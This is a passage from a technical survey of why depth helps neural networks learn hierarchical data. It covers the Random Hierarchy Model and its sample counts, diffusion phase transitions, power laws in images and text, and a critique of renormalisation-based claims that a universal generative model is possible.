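A small deep network that computes the right function is of little use if training cannot find it. Training usually relies on gradient descent, which starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them in the direction that reduces the error fastest. The number of training examples is also limited. For a task without special structure, the sample complexity, which is the number of examples a learner needs to reach a given accuracy, grows exponentially with the number of input variables.

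### Functions that deep networks can represent but not learn

*Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?* (Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, 2019) studies data with a fractal structure. Its simplest example is the Cantor set. The construction removes the middle third of the interval from 0 to 1, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on for n steps. The network has to distinguish points in the remaining pieces from points in the gaps.

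A deep network can fold the two halves of the set onto each other, so that it handles both at once, and then do the same at the next level. For n = 20, it needs 40 hidden layers of ten ReLU neurons each, whereas a network with one hidden layer needs over a million neurons, because the set has 2²⁰ pieces.

Whether training finds the deep solution depends on which gaps the examples come from. Suppose n = 50 and every gap point comes from a gap made in the last step. For a network with 100 hidden layers of 100 neurons, far more than the solution requires, the theorem implies that the initial gradient is exactly zero with a probability of at least 99%. The pieces left after 49 steps have so little total length that the bends in the untrained network almost certainly miss them, so the network is linear on each piece. Each piece contains one final gap in its centre, so the gap points and the set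 points have the same average position, and their contributions to the gradient cancel.

This is the gradient averaged over all possible data. A finite sample adds some randomness that can move the weights, but Malach and Shalev-Shwartz argue that the error surface is too flat for this movement to help.

Learning is easier if the gap points come from every level. With n = 5 and equal numbers of gap points from each level, a network that captures only the first three levels has an error of at most 20%. In experiments with 50,000 points from a two-dimensional version of this set, wide networks of depth five reached almost zero error, and deeper networks used their parameters more efficiently. Accuracy fell sharply when most of the gap points came from the finest levels. The same drop occurred with several other fractals, but not with wide networks on the Sierpinski triangle.

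Malach and Shalev-Shwartz conjecture that, in general, gradient descent cannot train a deep network to learn a function if shallow networks can do almost no better than guessing on it. If so, gradient descent could not learn the functions that produce the most extreme differences in size between deep and shallow networks, such as Telgarsky's zigzag. Depth would help in practice only where a shallow network already gets part of the answer right.

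### Mossel's family trees

Mossel proves that depth can be necessary for learning, using a model from evolutionary biology. Each species has a string of letters, such as its DNA. Every species in the family tree has d children, and each letter in a child's string is copied from the parent with probability λ and chosen at random otherwise. A label such as "dog" applies to one ancestor and all its descendants. The learner knows the strings of all present-day species and the labels of a few, and has to label the rest.

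Mossel defines a shallow algorithm as one that uses only summary counts of the labelled strings, such as how often each letter occurs at each position in strings labelled "dog". The deep algorithm compares whole strings to find close relatives, reconstructs their common ancestor's string, and repeats this up the tree.

Suppose d = 4 and λ = 0.4. After h generations, an average of 1.6^h descendants have inherited a given letter of the ancestor's string by unbroken copying. Random variation in the letter counts grows as 2^h, so the ancestor's influence on the counts, relative to this noise, is multiplied by 0.8 with each generation. But the lines of unbroken copying can continue indefinitely, because each member has on average 1.6 children that copy it faithfully. If the alphabet is large, these lines can be traced, because unrelated species rarely share a letter by chance.

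Mossel proves that the deep algorithm then succeeds with high probability if the strings are long enough and the labelled species are suitably spread over the tree. With four equally common labels and many generations, a shallow algorithm can barely exceed 25% accuracy.

The deep algorithm was designed for this model and is not a network trained by gradient descent. Mossel left open whether a network much shallower than the tree could perform the same inference. The tree also connects different examples, whereas the hierarchy in a photograph lies within a single example.

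### The Random Hierarchy Model

In *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) study data in which each example has a hierarchical structure. Their Random Hierarchy Model generates an input from its class label in L levels. At each level, it replaces every symbol with one of m possible groups, chosen at random, each containing s symbols from the next level's vocabulary. The m groups are called "synonyms" because they stand for the same higher-level symbol. The replacement rules are random but fixed for a given task. No two symbols share a synonym, so anyone who knows the rules can identify the original symbol from its group.

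Here is a small grammar of this kind, with two classes, two levels, s = 2 and m = 3.

| Symbol | Synonyms |
|---|---|
| Class A | pp, pq, qr |
| Class B | pr, qp, qq |
| p | ab, bc, ca |
| q | aa, bb, cc |
| r | ac, ba, cb |

Class A might expand into pq and then into bcaa. The learner sees only bcaa and the label A, never the symbols p, q and r. Single letters don't help it, because every letter is equally common in both classes at every position, but pairs do. If the two classes are equally common, two thirds of the inputs that begin with each of ab, bc and ca belong to class A, compared with one third for each of aa, bb and cc. By counting how often each pair appears in each class, the learner can discover which pairs are synonyms. It can then replace each pair with a single symbol, which leaves the same kind of problem with inputs half as long.

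This replacement is a coarse-graining step, but averaging could not perform it, because synonyms need not resemble each other. The labels specify which features matter, as Lin and colleagues require. The coarse description has the same form as the fine one but different rules, so the model has form invariance but not scale invariance.

### Why about n_c m^L examples are enough

With few examples, random variation hides the differences between pairs. Cagnetta and colleagues estimate when the differences become visible. Take n_c = 8 classes, m = 8 synonyms, a vocabulary of v = 8 symbols, s = 2 and L = 3:

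1. At a given position, a class can produce a pair through 8³ = 512 sequences of choices.
2. These sequences are spread over 64 possible pairs, so each pair receives eight on average. Because the rules are random, the actual number typically differs from eight by about √8, or 35%. This is the signal.
3. Among P training examples, about P/512 combine a given class with a given pair at this position. Sampling noise is therefore about 1/√(P/512).
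4. The noise falls to the level of the signal when P/512 = 8, so P = 4,096.

In general, the same reasoning gives n_c m^L. The number of possible inputs grows much faster with the number of levels.

| Levels | Symbols per input | Possible inputs | Examples for a deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 64 | 64 |
| 2 | 4 | 4,096 | 512 |
| 3 | 8 | 16.8 million | 4,096 |
| 4 | 16 | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 32,768 |

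Each doubling of the input length multiplies the number of training examples needed by eight, so the number grows polynomially, as the cube of the length, rather than exponentially.

In experiments, convolutional networks with L + 1 layers needed close to the number of training examples that the formula gives. Cagnetta and colleagues counted the task as learned when the error fell below a tenth of the error from guessing. They also replaced groups in the input with synonyms and measured how much each layer's activity changed. From the second layer on, the networks became insensitive to exchanges of the lowest-level synonyms, and each further layer became insensitive to synonyms one level higher. This happened at the same training-set size for every layer, which was about the size the formula gives.

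Networks with one hidden layer needed a number of examples proportional to the number of possible inputs just to reduce their error to 70% of the guessing level. These tests covered only two-level grammars, and no one has yet proved that shallow networks need exponentially many examples.

Depth alone was not enough either. Deep networks failed in the "lazy" regime, where the weights barely change and the network learns no new features. They also failed when Cagnetta and colleagues chose rules that removed every correlation between groups and classes. The error stayed close to that of random guessing, even after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs. The simplest case is parity, the task of deciding whether the number of ones in a string of bits is odd. Knowing only some of the bits reveals nothing about the answer, so a network has no partial solution to improve on. This fits Malach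 and Shalev-Shwartz's conjecture.

For CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, Cagnetta and colleagues assume three levels and 5 to 15 synonyms, and estimate that a network needs roughly 1,000 to 30,000 training examples. They find this comparable to what modern networks need. But nobody has measured the number of levels or synonyms in photographs, and the range is too wide to test the estimate well.

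### A proof for training layer by layer

*Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* proves the positive half of the claim, that a deep convolutional network can learn this hierarchical data efficiently. The network needs m^L examples, up to factors that grow more slowly in the cases considered.

Training starts with the layer nearest the input. Each layer learns by simple regression to predict the final label from a single group of symbols, and its output approximates the class probabilities given that group. Synonyms have the same class probabilities, so they receive nearly the same output and the next layer can treat them as one symbol. The proof shows that the errors do not build up from layer to layer.

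The method differs from ordinary training, which adjusts all layers together. The network's design also assumes that s is known, so that each layer groups the right symbols.

### When the tree is not fixed

In the original model, every symbol expands into the same number of parts, so the boundaries between groups are known in advance, whereas in language they have to be inferred. In *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics*, Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026) let each symbol expand into either two or three parts, so the string abc could be one group of three, or a pair followed by the start of another group. The same ambiguity arises in a sentence that begins "the complex houses", where "houses" may turn out to be a verb.

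Parley and colleagues analyse an algorithm that measures how pairs and triples of neighbouring symbols correlate with the label, averaged over all positions. It subtracts from each triple the correlation due to the pairs inside it and uses the remaining correlations to identify groups of synonyms. Then it marks every place where a higher-level symbol could fit and repeats the procedure. Some of these candidates are wrong, but Parley and colleagues prove that the effect of the wrong ones becomes negligible as the vocabulary grows.

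If each symbol has m₂ two-part and m₃ three-part rules, and both kinds are equally likely, the number of examples grows as

8^(L−1) v m₃ m₂^(L−1).

An extra level therefore multiplies the number of examples needed by 8m₂, compared with m for a fixed tree. The total remains polynomial in typical sentence length.

Parley and colleagues used synthetic grammars to test the conjecture that trained networks follow this formula. For three levels, with a quarter of all possible groups allowed, the formula predicts that doubling the vocabulary requires 32 times as many examples. Convolutional networks matched this prediction. In an easier setting with little ambiguity, transformers (the type of network behind most language models) also followed the predicted growth. A network designed around groups of two and three needed far fewer examples than a transformer at three levels, although the number grew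 at the same rate. When whole sentences were ambiguous, so that no method could always identify the class, convolutional networks reached the best possible performance.

All branches of these trees still have the same depth. In natural language, a grammar rule can apply inside its own result, as when a clause contains another clause. The theory does not yet cover this recursion.

### Learning without labels

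A generator has no class label, but one part of the data can take its place. A language model predicts the next word, so the useful signal is the correlation between that word and groups of earlier words. Parley and colleagues report that earlier studies of fixed trees found the same recursive grouping in next-word prediction and in diffusion models.

In the classification experiments, all levels became learnable at about the same number of examples. A language model should instead learn the lowest-level groups first and higher-level symbols later, because it needs more data to detect correlations over longer distances. Parley and colleagues expect this to hold for varying trees too, but have not worked out how many examples this would take.

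### U-Nets as belief propagation

A diffusion model has to estimate the clean data from a noisy version. If a known tree generated the data, belief propagation computes this estimate exactly. In an upward pass, each node combines the evidence from its children and passes a list of probabilities to its parent, as in the earlier example with three observed bits. In a downward pass, each node receives the evidence from the rest of the tree, excluding what it supplied itself so that the calculation doesn't count that evidence twice.

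Mei (2025) shows in *U-Nets as Belief Propagation* that the U-Net, a common network for diffusion models, can imitate both passes. A U-Net shrinks an image in stages, which corresponds to the upward pass, and then enlarges it again, which corresponds to the downward pass. Skip connections copy results from the first half of the network to the second, supplying the stored evidence that the downward pass has to subtract.

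Mei also proves that the number of training examples needed for classification or denoising grows only polynomially with the number of inputs, d. For classification with two-valued variables and three children per node, the bound is about d⁴/ε⁶, where ε is the permitted error. With 81 inputs and ε = 0.1, this is about 4 × 10¹³ before other factors, so the bound shows how the requirement grows but is not a practical estimate.

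The bounds apply to the network that fits the training data best, and it is not known whether gradient descent finds that network. Mei also assumes that siblings are independent once their parent is known and that every combination of parent and child is possible. The Random Hierarchy Model breaks both assumptions, because its rules generate all the symbols in a group together and forbid many combinations.

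### An abrupt change of class

If a diffusion model adds some noise to a photograph and then removes it, the result is a different picture. In *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024) did this to 10,000 ImageNet photographs with varying amounts of noise, then compared the old and new pictures using the layers of a trained classifier. At a noise level about halfway through the noising process, similarity in the final layer dropped sharply, which indicates a change of class. Similarity in the early layers declined smoothly, and after the transition it was higher than in any other layers. In one case, a leopard became a butterfly with the same colours and black spots.

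The Random Hierarchy Model reproduces this behaviour. Let p be the probability that belief propagation assigns to the correct symbol at one level, with the remainder spread evenly over the other symbols. Averaging over random rules gives the probability one level up:

p′ = [pˢ + f(1 − pˢ)(m − 1)/(mv − 1)] / [pˢ + f(1 − pˢ)],

where f is the share of all possible groups that the rules allow. For v = 32, m = 8 and s = 2, f is ¼. The table follows two slightly different starting values up the tree.

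| Levels up | Starting at 35% | Starting at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 25% |
| 2 | 41% | 21% |
| 4 | 54% | 14% |
| 6 | 74% | 6% |
| 8 | 90% | 3.5% |
| 10 | 97% | 3.1% |

The last figure is chance level, 1 in 32. The threshold is p = 29%, so a small increase in noise across it can make the class of a deep tree impossible to recover, even though it barely changes the evidence about individual symbols.

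This calculation works like an RG flow, with one parameter that changes from level to level and an unstable fixed point at the transition. Near p = 1, each level multiplies small errors by sf, which is ½ here. The errors shrink because neighbouring symbols correct them, so they are irrelevant in the RG sense. If sf is greater than 1, small errors grow, and any noise destroys the information about the class in a sufficiently deep tree. This happens in the grammar with 16.8 million inputs, because its rules allow every pair and so sf = 2.

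Low-level features survive the abrupt change of class, which is stronger evidence of a hierarchy than the change itself. An abrupt change would not by itself point to a hierarchy, because it also occurs in data that simply fall into separate clusters. The survival of low-level features need not conflict with the earlier finding that noise hides fine detail first, because the levels of a grammar and the wavelengths of an image are different notions of scale. Colour, for example, is a low-level feature but can extend over a whole wing.

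### Changes that come in blocks

A hidden tree should also affect which parts of the data change together. Changing a symbol high in the tree alters everything below it, so near the transition the changes should come in large blocks. *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models* (Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues, 2024) derives this for the Random Hierarchy Model. In an infinitely deep tree, the distance over which changes are correlated becomes infinite at the transition. In simulations with nine levels and the parameters of the last table, this distance peaked at a noise level of 0.74, close to the 0.73 that follows from the formula for p′.

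They then tested the prediction on Wikipedia text and ImageNet photographs with existing diffusion models. In the text, the correlation length of the changes peaked at an intermediate amount of noise, as predicted. The results for photographs agreed qualitatively with the prediction. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) also presents these experiments, and states that the core findings about noise and hierarchy hold for flow matching too.

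These results are evidence of a hierarchy in real data, but they do not identify its rules or show that it is a tree. Correlation lengths also peak in systems without hidden symbols, such as the Ising model at its critical point. Researchers who described images using wavelet coefficients found a dependency structure that is not tree-like, though Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart suggest that this may result from using wavelets as the hidden variables.

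## Whether scale invariance leads to a universal model

Data with a hidden hierarchy can be easier to learn, but they do not necessarily look alike at every scale. Friston and colleagues use this stronger property, scale invariance, to argue for a universal generative model. In physics, scale invariance and universality are connected through the fixed points of the RG. Whether this connection helps a generative model depends on what "universal" means and how close real data are to scale invariant.

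### Five properties that can come apart

| Property | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | The data arise through a sequence of simpler steps | The Planck satellite's readings |
| Form invariance | The coarse description has the same form as the fine one, with new parameters | The Ising chain at J = 1 |
| Scale invariance | Coarse-graining and rescaling leave the statistics unchanged | The two-dimensional Ising model at its critical point, at large scales |
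| Universality in physics | Systems with different details share their large-scale behaviour | Magnets and fluids near their critical points |
| Universal representation | The model form can match any distribution | A table that lists the probability of every possible image |

Data can have one of these properties without the others. The levels of the Planck hierarchy are a list of parameters, a spectrum and several kinds of map, so they have no common form. The Ising chain keeps its form but loses its order as the scale grows. Yasuda and Bischoff build a hierarchy of models without assuming scale invariance. They leave out the rescaling step, so the system's state becomes increasingly Gaussian. They also give the network the scale as an input so that its predictions can vary with scale.

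Scale invariance does not determine a unique distribution. Consider images made by adding waves with independent Gaussian amplitudes, whose variance falls as k^(−a), where k is the wavenumber. Coarse-graining and rescaling multiply all the variances by the same constant, which a change of contrast can undo. These images are therefore scale invariant for every value of a, and each value gives a different distribution.

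A model that must be scale invariant can't be universal, because it excludes every distribution that isn't scale invariant, including the Ising chain at J = 1. The table of probabilities can represent any distribution because nothing restricts it, but this lack of restriction also makes it far too large to store or learn.

### Sparse coupling and renormalisability

Friston and colleagues start from the premise that any random dynamical system with sparse coupling is renormalisable. But a single step of coarse-graining can destroy sparse coupling. Suppose a hidden spin is linked to each of 1,000 visible spins, which have no other links. Summing out the hidden spin couples all 499,500 pairs of visible spins directly, and larger groups as well. One can still say that the description keeps its form if the original description allows every possible coupling, but then every system counts as renormalisable.

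Friston and colleagues cite *Uncomputably Complex Renormalisation Group Flows* (Watson, Onorati and Cubitt, 2021) for its account of the RG, but Watson and colleagues are more cautious. They note that physicists have no agreed definition of an RG scheme, and that a scheme designed for one family of Hamiltonians may not meet the usual conditions when applied to another.

The next premise is that a model of renormalisable data must be renormalisable too. A perfect model's output shares every statistical property of the data, but its internal structure can be quite different. For example, a generator that draws one spin at a time, row by row, can in principle reproduce the critical Ising model exactly. Friston and colleagues also point out, correctly, that the same rule of inference applies at every level of their models. But Bayes' theorem applies to every probabilistic model, so this gives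 no reason to expect the data to be alike at every level.

### Detail that physics can forget

A more basic difficulty in going from scale invariance to universality is that a generator has to restore the details that coarse-graining removes. A magnet and a fluid share their critical exponents because the details that distinguish them disappear under coarse-graining. But a picture of the fluid must contain moving molecules and a picture of the magnet must contain spins on a lattice, and the shared exponents do not determine either.

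Rançon, Rançon and colleagues (2025), in *Dreaming up scale invariance via inverse renormalization group*, make this precise for the two-dimensional Ising model. They coarse-grain by majority vote, replacing each 2 × 2 block with a single spin that takes the majority value, or a random one if there is a tie. This rule is the same at every temperature, but the rule for restoring the detail must depend on temperature. At infinite temperature, a block that was replaced by a +1 spin contains four +1 spins only one time in eight, while near absolute zero it almost always does.

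### Sharing parameters across scales

Scale invariance does help once the kind of data is fixed. At the critical point one network can serve for every level, as in Hasenfratz and colleagues' generator, and Rançon and colleagues show how small this network can be. Each application doubles the width of the grid in three steps:

1. Replace each coarse spin with a 2 × 2 block of copies.
2. For each site, compute a weighted sum h of the nine spins in the 3 × 3 square around it. Symmetry leaves only three different weights, for the centre, the sides and the corners.
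3. Set the spin at that site to +1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2h)), and to −1 otherwise.

They trained the network on a million critical configurations of 32 × 32 spins. They applied the network seven times, starting from a single random spin, to produce grids of 128 × 128. The table shows how fast two quantities grow with the width of the grid. The first is the susceptibility, which measures fluctuations in the magnetisation, and the second measures how the magnetisation varies with the energy.

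| Source of configurations | Exponent for susceptibility | Exponent for magnetisation and energy |
|---|---|---|
| Exact theory | 1.75 | 1 |
| Conventional simulation | 1.749 | 1.020 |
| Network with 3 weights | 1.805 | 1.155 |
| Network with 6 weights | 1.782 | 1.112 |
| Network with 10 weights | 1.778 | 1.096 |

With three weights, the susceptibility grew by a factor of 12.2 between widths of 32 and 128, compared with 11.3 in theory. Adding layers did not help significantly. The rescaled distribution of the magnetisation had the same shape at every width, but the shape was slightly wrong, so the network had learned scale invariance more accurately than it had learned the Ising model. Starting from simulated 8 × 8 configurations instead of a single spin corrected most of this error.

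These weights work at every scale of one kind of data, but other temperatures would need other weights. Universality in the physicist's sense could extend this sharing a little. In conventional simulations, Rançon and colleagues found that a single majority vote brought the critical couplings very close to the fixed point. Generators for different magnets in the same universality class could therefore share their coarser levels and differ only in the finest ones. Extending this to photographs, speech and text would first require showing that they approach a common fixed point.

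Friston and colleagues use "universal" in a weaker sense, to describe only the form of the model. An RGM is probably universal in this sense, since it can give a separate state to every pattern in its data. But a table of probabilities can also represent every pattern, and it does not need scale invariance. To improve on the table, the RGM would have to work with fewer parameters or examples, and testing that requires the benchmarks Friston and colleagues declined to run.

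### Scaling in photographs

Sharing parameters across scales makes sense for data that are at least roughly scale invariant, and photographs are the best-documented case. Batterman and Woodward report that in Ruderman and Bialek's woodland photographs, the variance of waves with wavenumber k fell as k^(−(2−η)), with η = 0.19, so doubling the wavelength multiplied the variance by about 3.5. When Ruderman reduced every pixel to black or white, η rose only to 0.20.

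Later measurements agree on an exponent near −2. *On scale-invariant properties in natural images and their simulations* (2022) reports a slope close to −2 over at least a tenfold range of wavenumbers, using 12,000 patches from the van Hateren collection of photographs. *Multiscale Relevance of Natural Images* (2023) gives −2.0 ± 0.1 for a photograph of the Okavango Delta in Botswana, divided into 15 patches. *Everything at Every Scale* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) finds about −2 in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The number of waves with wavenumbers between k and 2k grows as k², so if the variance of each wave falls as k^(−2), every doubling of the wavelength contributes the same total contrast.

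A power spectrum measures only correlations between pairs of pixels. *Thermodynamics of natural images* (2008) describes a stricter test on woodland photographs converted to black and white pixels. A 3 × 3 pixel patch can form 512 patterns, and the frequencies of these patterns stayed the same after coarse-graining by blocks. This is evidence that the joint distribution of the nine pixels is scale invariant.

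Ruderman explained the scaling with a model in which cardboard shapes of random sizes and shades of grey fall onto a plane one after another, later ones partly covering earlier ones. If the density of sizes s falls as s^(−(3+η)), the spectrum falls as k^(−(2−η)). With η = 0, the shapes between any size and twice that size cover the same total area. With η = 0.19, that area falls by 12% with each doubling of size.

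*Cloud Diffusion Part 1* (2025) repeats this explanation, but *Dead leaves and the dirty ground* (2012) describes a dispute about it. Balboa and colleagues simulated images whose object sizes followed an exponential distribution, which Ruderman had said would not give a power law. The spectra were still nearly power laws, and the group concluded that the cause is occlusion, which is one object covering another. On either account, the scaling comes from how objects overlap in a picture, and we can learn little from it about what the objects are.

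The spectrum omits most of the information a generator needs. Every patch of the Okavango photograph had nearly the same spectrum, although their content differed. An image made from random Gaussian waves with the right variances also has this spectrum, but it looks more like clouds than a wood. A Gaussian distribution can have any exponent, so the departure of Ruderman's exponent from 2, which Batterman and Woodward take as a sign of non-Gaussian structure, does not establish it. The excess of extreme contrasts mentioned earlier is better evidence.

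Levi and Oz compared several image datasets, including handwritten digits, clothing and photographs. In every dataset, the variances of the main patterns of variation, ranked from largest to smallest, followed a power law over much of the range. This power law is the statistic the datasets most clearly share, but suitably correlated Gaussian noise produced the same kind of curve.

The exponent also differs between images. *Dead leaves and the dirty ground* notes that the spectra of mammograms typically fall more steeply than those of natural scenes. Chen and colleagues write that natural images are approximately scale invariant only when averaged over many scenes.

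### Diffusion models that assume scale invariance

Chen and colleagues designed a diffusion model, SKILD, around the spectrum of photographs. Let S(k) be the measured variance of a wave with wavenumber k. As λ grows from zero, their process turns the wave's amplitude φ_k into

e^(−k²λ/2) φ_k + √(1 − e^(−k²λ)) √S(k) ε_k,

where ε_k is standard Gaussian noise. If S(k) is exactly 1/k², this is the RG schedule with the exponential cutoff described earlier, with λ = 1/Λ². The noise replaces each wave's lost variance, so the spectrum stays the same throughout. For scale-invariant data, a small patch early in the process looks statistically like a large patch later on. Chen and colleagues describe the RG as an analogy and do not claim to carry out an exact RG transformation.

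On CIFAR-10, SKILD reached an FID of 2.61 (lower is better). Among the other models they list that treat scales or frequencies separately, the best scored 4.01, while EDM, an ordinary diffusion model, scored 1.97. They then changed one part of SKILD's design at a time. With a nearly flat noise spectrum the FID rose to 20.0, and with the same rate of decay for every wave it rose to 5.35. They conclude that both parts are necessary for scale invariance and good images. But EDM has flat noise and a uniform rate of decay, and it scored better than SKILD. The experiment therefore shows that the two parts of SKILD depend on each other, but not that good images require scale invariance.

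The assumption of scale invariance fails at the largest scales, because an image has edges and often a single main object. During training, the FID reached its best value early and then worsened. Chen and colleagues trace this to the last part of the noising process, where only the longest waves still carry information. They fixed it either by generating the blurred starting image with a separate small network or by adding labels for the class of object, so the model has to be supplemented at one particular scale.

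SKILD can also sharpen images by starting the reverse process partway through. A single trained model enlarged ImageNet pictures by any factor from two to eight. At a factor of four, it beat ten other methods on three measures of perceived quality, though several of those methods reproduced the original pixels more accurately. The comparison favours SKILD somewhat, because its own process made the inputs by partly noising the original images. Chen and colleagues leave the handling of images degraded by real cameras or file compression to future work.

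The critical Ising model offers a more exact test, since a plausible picture can still have the wrong correlations. SKILD restored 128 × 128 configurations from an effective resolution of 32 × 32. In these configurations, correlations among the four corners of a square closely matched the true values at every size tested. Those from SR3, a diffusion model made for enlarging images, clearly deviated.

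These results support assuming scale invariance when designing models for some data, but they do not make the model universal, since Chen and colleagues measured a spectrum and trained a network for each kind of data. The network also receives the current step of the process as an input, so it need not apply the same rule at every scale.

### Power laws in text

Symbols in text can't be averaged like pixel brightness, so researchers measure the mutual information between two symbols, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. *Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics* (Lin and Tegmark, 2016) compares two ways of generating a sequence. In a Markov chain, mutual information falls exponentially with the distance between the symbols, apart from special cases where it levels off at a constant. In a context-free grammar, which expands symbols into groups of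 symbols as the Random Hierarchy Model does, it can instead fall as a power of the distance.

The difference arises because symbols far apart in the sequence can be only a few steps apart in the tree. Suppose each symbol is 0 or 1 and has a 90% chance of matching its predecessor. The correlation between two symbols is then 0.8 to the power of the number of steps between them. In a chain, symbols 64 places apart are separated by 64 steps. In a tree where every symbol has two children, the path between them typically goes up about six levels to a common ancestor and down six, for a total of about 12 steps. The table gives the mutual information in bits.

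| Distance | Steps in the tree | Chain | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 16 | 8 | 0.0006 | 0.020 |
| 64 | 12 | 3 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.003 |
| 256 | 16 | 2 × 10⁻⁵⁰ | 0.0006 |

In the tree, the mutual information falls roughly as the distance to the power −1.3. Lin and Tegmark measured this quantity in English and French text, the notes of a Bach partita and human chromosome 5. In all of them it fell roughly as a power law, much as it does along a line of spins taken from the critical Ising model. Most of the information at long distances seemed to come from poems in the French text and from formatting code in Wikipedia. Lin and Tegmark also trained a recurrent network, which keeps a running memory of earlier characters, on Wikipedia. The text it generated had about the right mutual information at short distances but too little at long ones.

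Many researchers have since treated a power law as evidence of hidden hierarchy, even in birdsong and the actions of chimpanzees. Nakaishi, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Relationship between the Power Law and Hierarchical Structures*, tested the reasoning on the grammatical trees of sentences. They used about a million sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, 3.4 million from Wikipedia and 82,000 in Japanese. Lin and Tegmark's explanation makes three assumptions about such trees, and none of them held:

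- Mutual information should fall exponentially with the number of steps through the tree. It fell more like a power law.
- The trees should be balanced, so that distance along the sentence grows exponentially with distance through the tree. In the newspaper sentences, doubling the distance through the tree multiplied the distance along the sentence by only about 1.6.
- Once the types of two phrases are known, their contents should be independent. They were not, even for phrases far apart in the tree.

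Sentences have hierarchical grammar and their words show power-law correlations, but the hierarchy does not produce the power law in the way Lin and Tegmark proposed. The hierarchy of chapters, sections and paragraphs might still produce it that way over longer distances, but there are too few annotated texts to test this. Nakaishi and colleagues also warn that a network's success in learning artificial context-free grammars does not explain how it learns natural syntax. This limits what we can learn about language from the Random Hierarchy Model.

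### Preferred sizes and exact rules

Some familiar data have features of a definite size. In a collection of aligned portraits, the eyes are always about the same number of pixels apart, so halving the size of a portrait gives a picture unlike any in the collection. Yet Masuki and Ashida found that the spectrum of face photographs falls roughly as k^(−2). A collection can therefore pass the usual test of scale invariance, a power-law spectrum, even when it is clearly not scale invariant.

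A printed page has letters of one height and evenly spaced lines. Averaging over blocks as large as a letter leaves grey stripes, which preserve the page's layout but almost none of its content. A generator that works from such averages would fix the layout first and then have to choose the words at the finest scales. At those scales, it would have to keep the spelling consistent across neighbouring patches and the argument consistent across distant ones.

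Program code has exact rules that apply over any distance. A bracket needs a partner, and a name must have the same spelling a thousand lines later. Lin and Tegmark point out that a Markov model that handles brackets by remembering the last 100 characters needs more than 26^100 (about 10^141) parameters, while a program that counts the open brackets needs one number. The rule is simple given this count, but not given an average over neighbouring characters.

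Bit strings with an even number of ones show how much depends on this choice of summary. Replacing each pair of bits with 0 if they agree and 1 if they differ turns a random string of this kind into another of half the length. The data are then exactly scale invariant, and one simple rule generates them at every level. But if one keeps every second bit instead, the bits left after a single step are independent coin tosses, and the rule is lost. One cannot tell from local statistics which summary to use, for the same reason that parity was hard to learn in the previous section, so even exact scale invariance does not make data easy to learn.

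Encrypted files are a more extreme case. To anyone without the key, the output of a good cipher looks like coin tosses, which are scale invariant. A random bit generator would match every statistic they could practically measure, but almost none of its files would decrypt to anything readable.

In a table of customer records, the columns have no natural order or distance between them, so it is unclear what coarse-graining would mean. Batterman and Woodward suggest that deep networks suit the smooth regions and sharp edges of images, and cite earlier studies in which such networks did less well on tabular data.

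Data with a preferred size are a problem for a model that uses the same parameters at every scale, but not for renormalisation itself. Masuki and Ashida's generator handles such data because it can behave differently at each scale. Exact rules over long distances are harder, because a local generator can enforce them only if its coarse description contains the right information. The mismatched eyes in their larger face images are a mild example of this difficulty.

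### Renormalisation flows that no program can predict

Even when every step of the RG is well defined and easy to compute, the result of repeating it can be impossible to predict. Watson and colleagues prove this for quantum particles on a square grid. Each particle interacts only with its neighbours, by the same rules throughout the grid. One parameter of these rules encodes the input to a universal computer, and the state of lowest energy contains a record of the computation. If the program halts, the energy of this state is higher.

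Their RG step merges 2 × 2 blocks of particles and discards high-energy states. Repeating it leads to one of two fixed points, one with a definite energy gap between the lowest state and all others, and one with no gap. Whether the program halts determines which fixed point the system approaches. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can decide whether a program halts, so no general method can predict the flow.

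The proof follows one coefficient of the Hamiltonian. After k steps, this coefficient equals −2^k if the coarse-graining has not yet reached a halted computation. If the program halts, the coefficient eventually gains a term that grows as 4^k and comes to dominate. Two systems can therefore stay almost identical for an enormous number of steps before suddenly separating, and no computable formula bounds that number.

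The flow in Watson and colleagues' system is less predictable than a chaotic flow. In a chaotic flow, a small difference between two starting points grows exponentially, but someone who knows the starting point exactly can in principle calculate where the flow leads. In Watson and colleagues' system, even someone who knows every parameter exactly cannot calculate this.

This matters for the first premise of the universality argument because the system is sparsely coupled and its Hamiltonian keeps its form under an efficiently computable RG step. Friston and colleagues' conditions therefore do not guarantee a general method for working out large-scale behaviour from small-scale rules.

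The consequences for learning are much more limited. The theorem concerns an infinite grid and unlimited renormalisation steps, while an image 1,024 pixels wide allows only ten halvings, each of which a computer can carry out. A learner also has examples of the large-scale behaviour and need not derive it from microscopic rules. Watson and colleagues call their Hamiltonian "highly artificial". Each particle has an enormous number of possible states, and the interactions depend on the parameter in a way that is unlikely in nature. For generative models, the one-way functions discussed earlier are a more practical obstacle, because they make inference infeasible on inputs of ordinary size.

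## Whether coarse-to-fine order and greater depth pay in trained models

If renormalisation is a good guide to design, the benefits should appear in large trained models. Generators that settle the broad outline first should make better images for the same amount of computation, and deeper networks should use their extra layers to build on the results of earlier ones. But a multiscale or deeper model can also perform better for other reasons. It may be easier to train, or it may suit the hardware, which runs operations much faster in parallel than in sequence.

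### Ordinary diffusion already works from coarse to fine

A diffusion model can work from coarse to fine without a pyramid of resolutions, because white noise hides the fine detail of a photograph first. *Diffusion is spectral autoregression* (Dieleman, 2024) describes each step of generation as roughly predicting the next finer waves from the coarser ones. Suppose the variance of the image's waves falls with wavenumber k as k^(−2), and the noisy image contains a share t of noise and 1 − t of image. The finest waves that stand out from the noise then have a wavenumber proportional to (1 − t)/t. Reducing the noise from 90% to 50% raises this limit ninefold, and reducing it to 10% raises it ninefold again.

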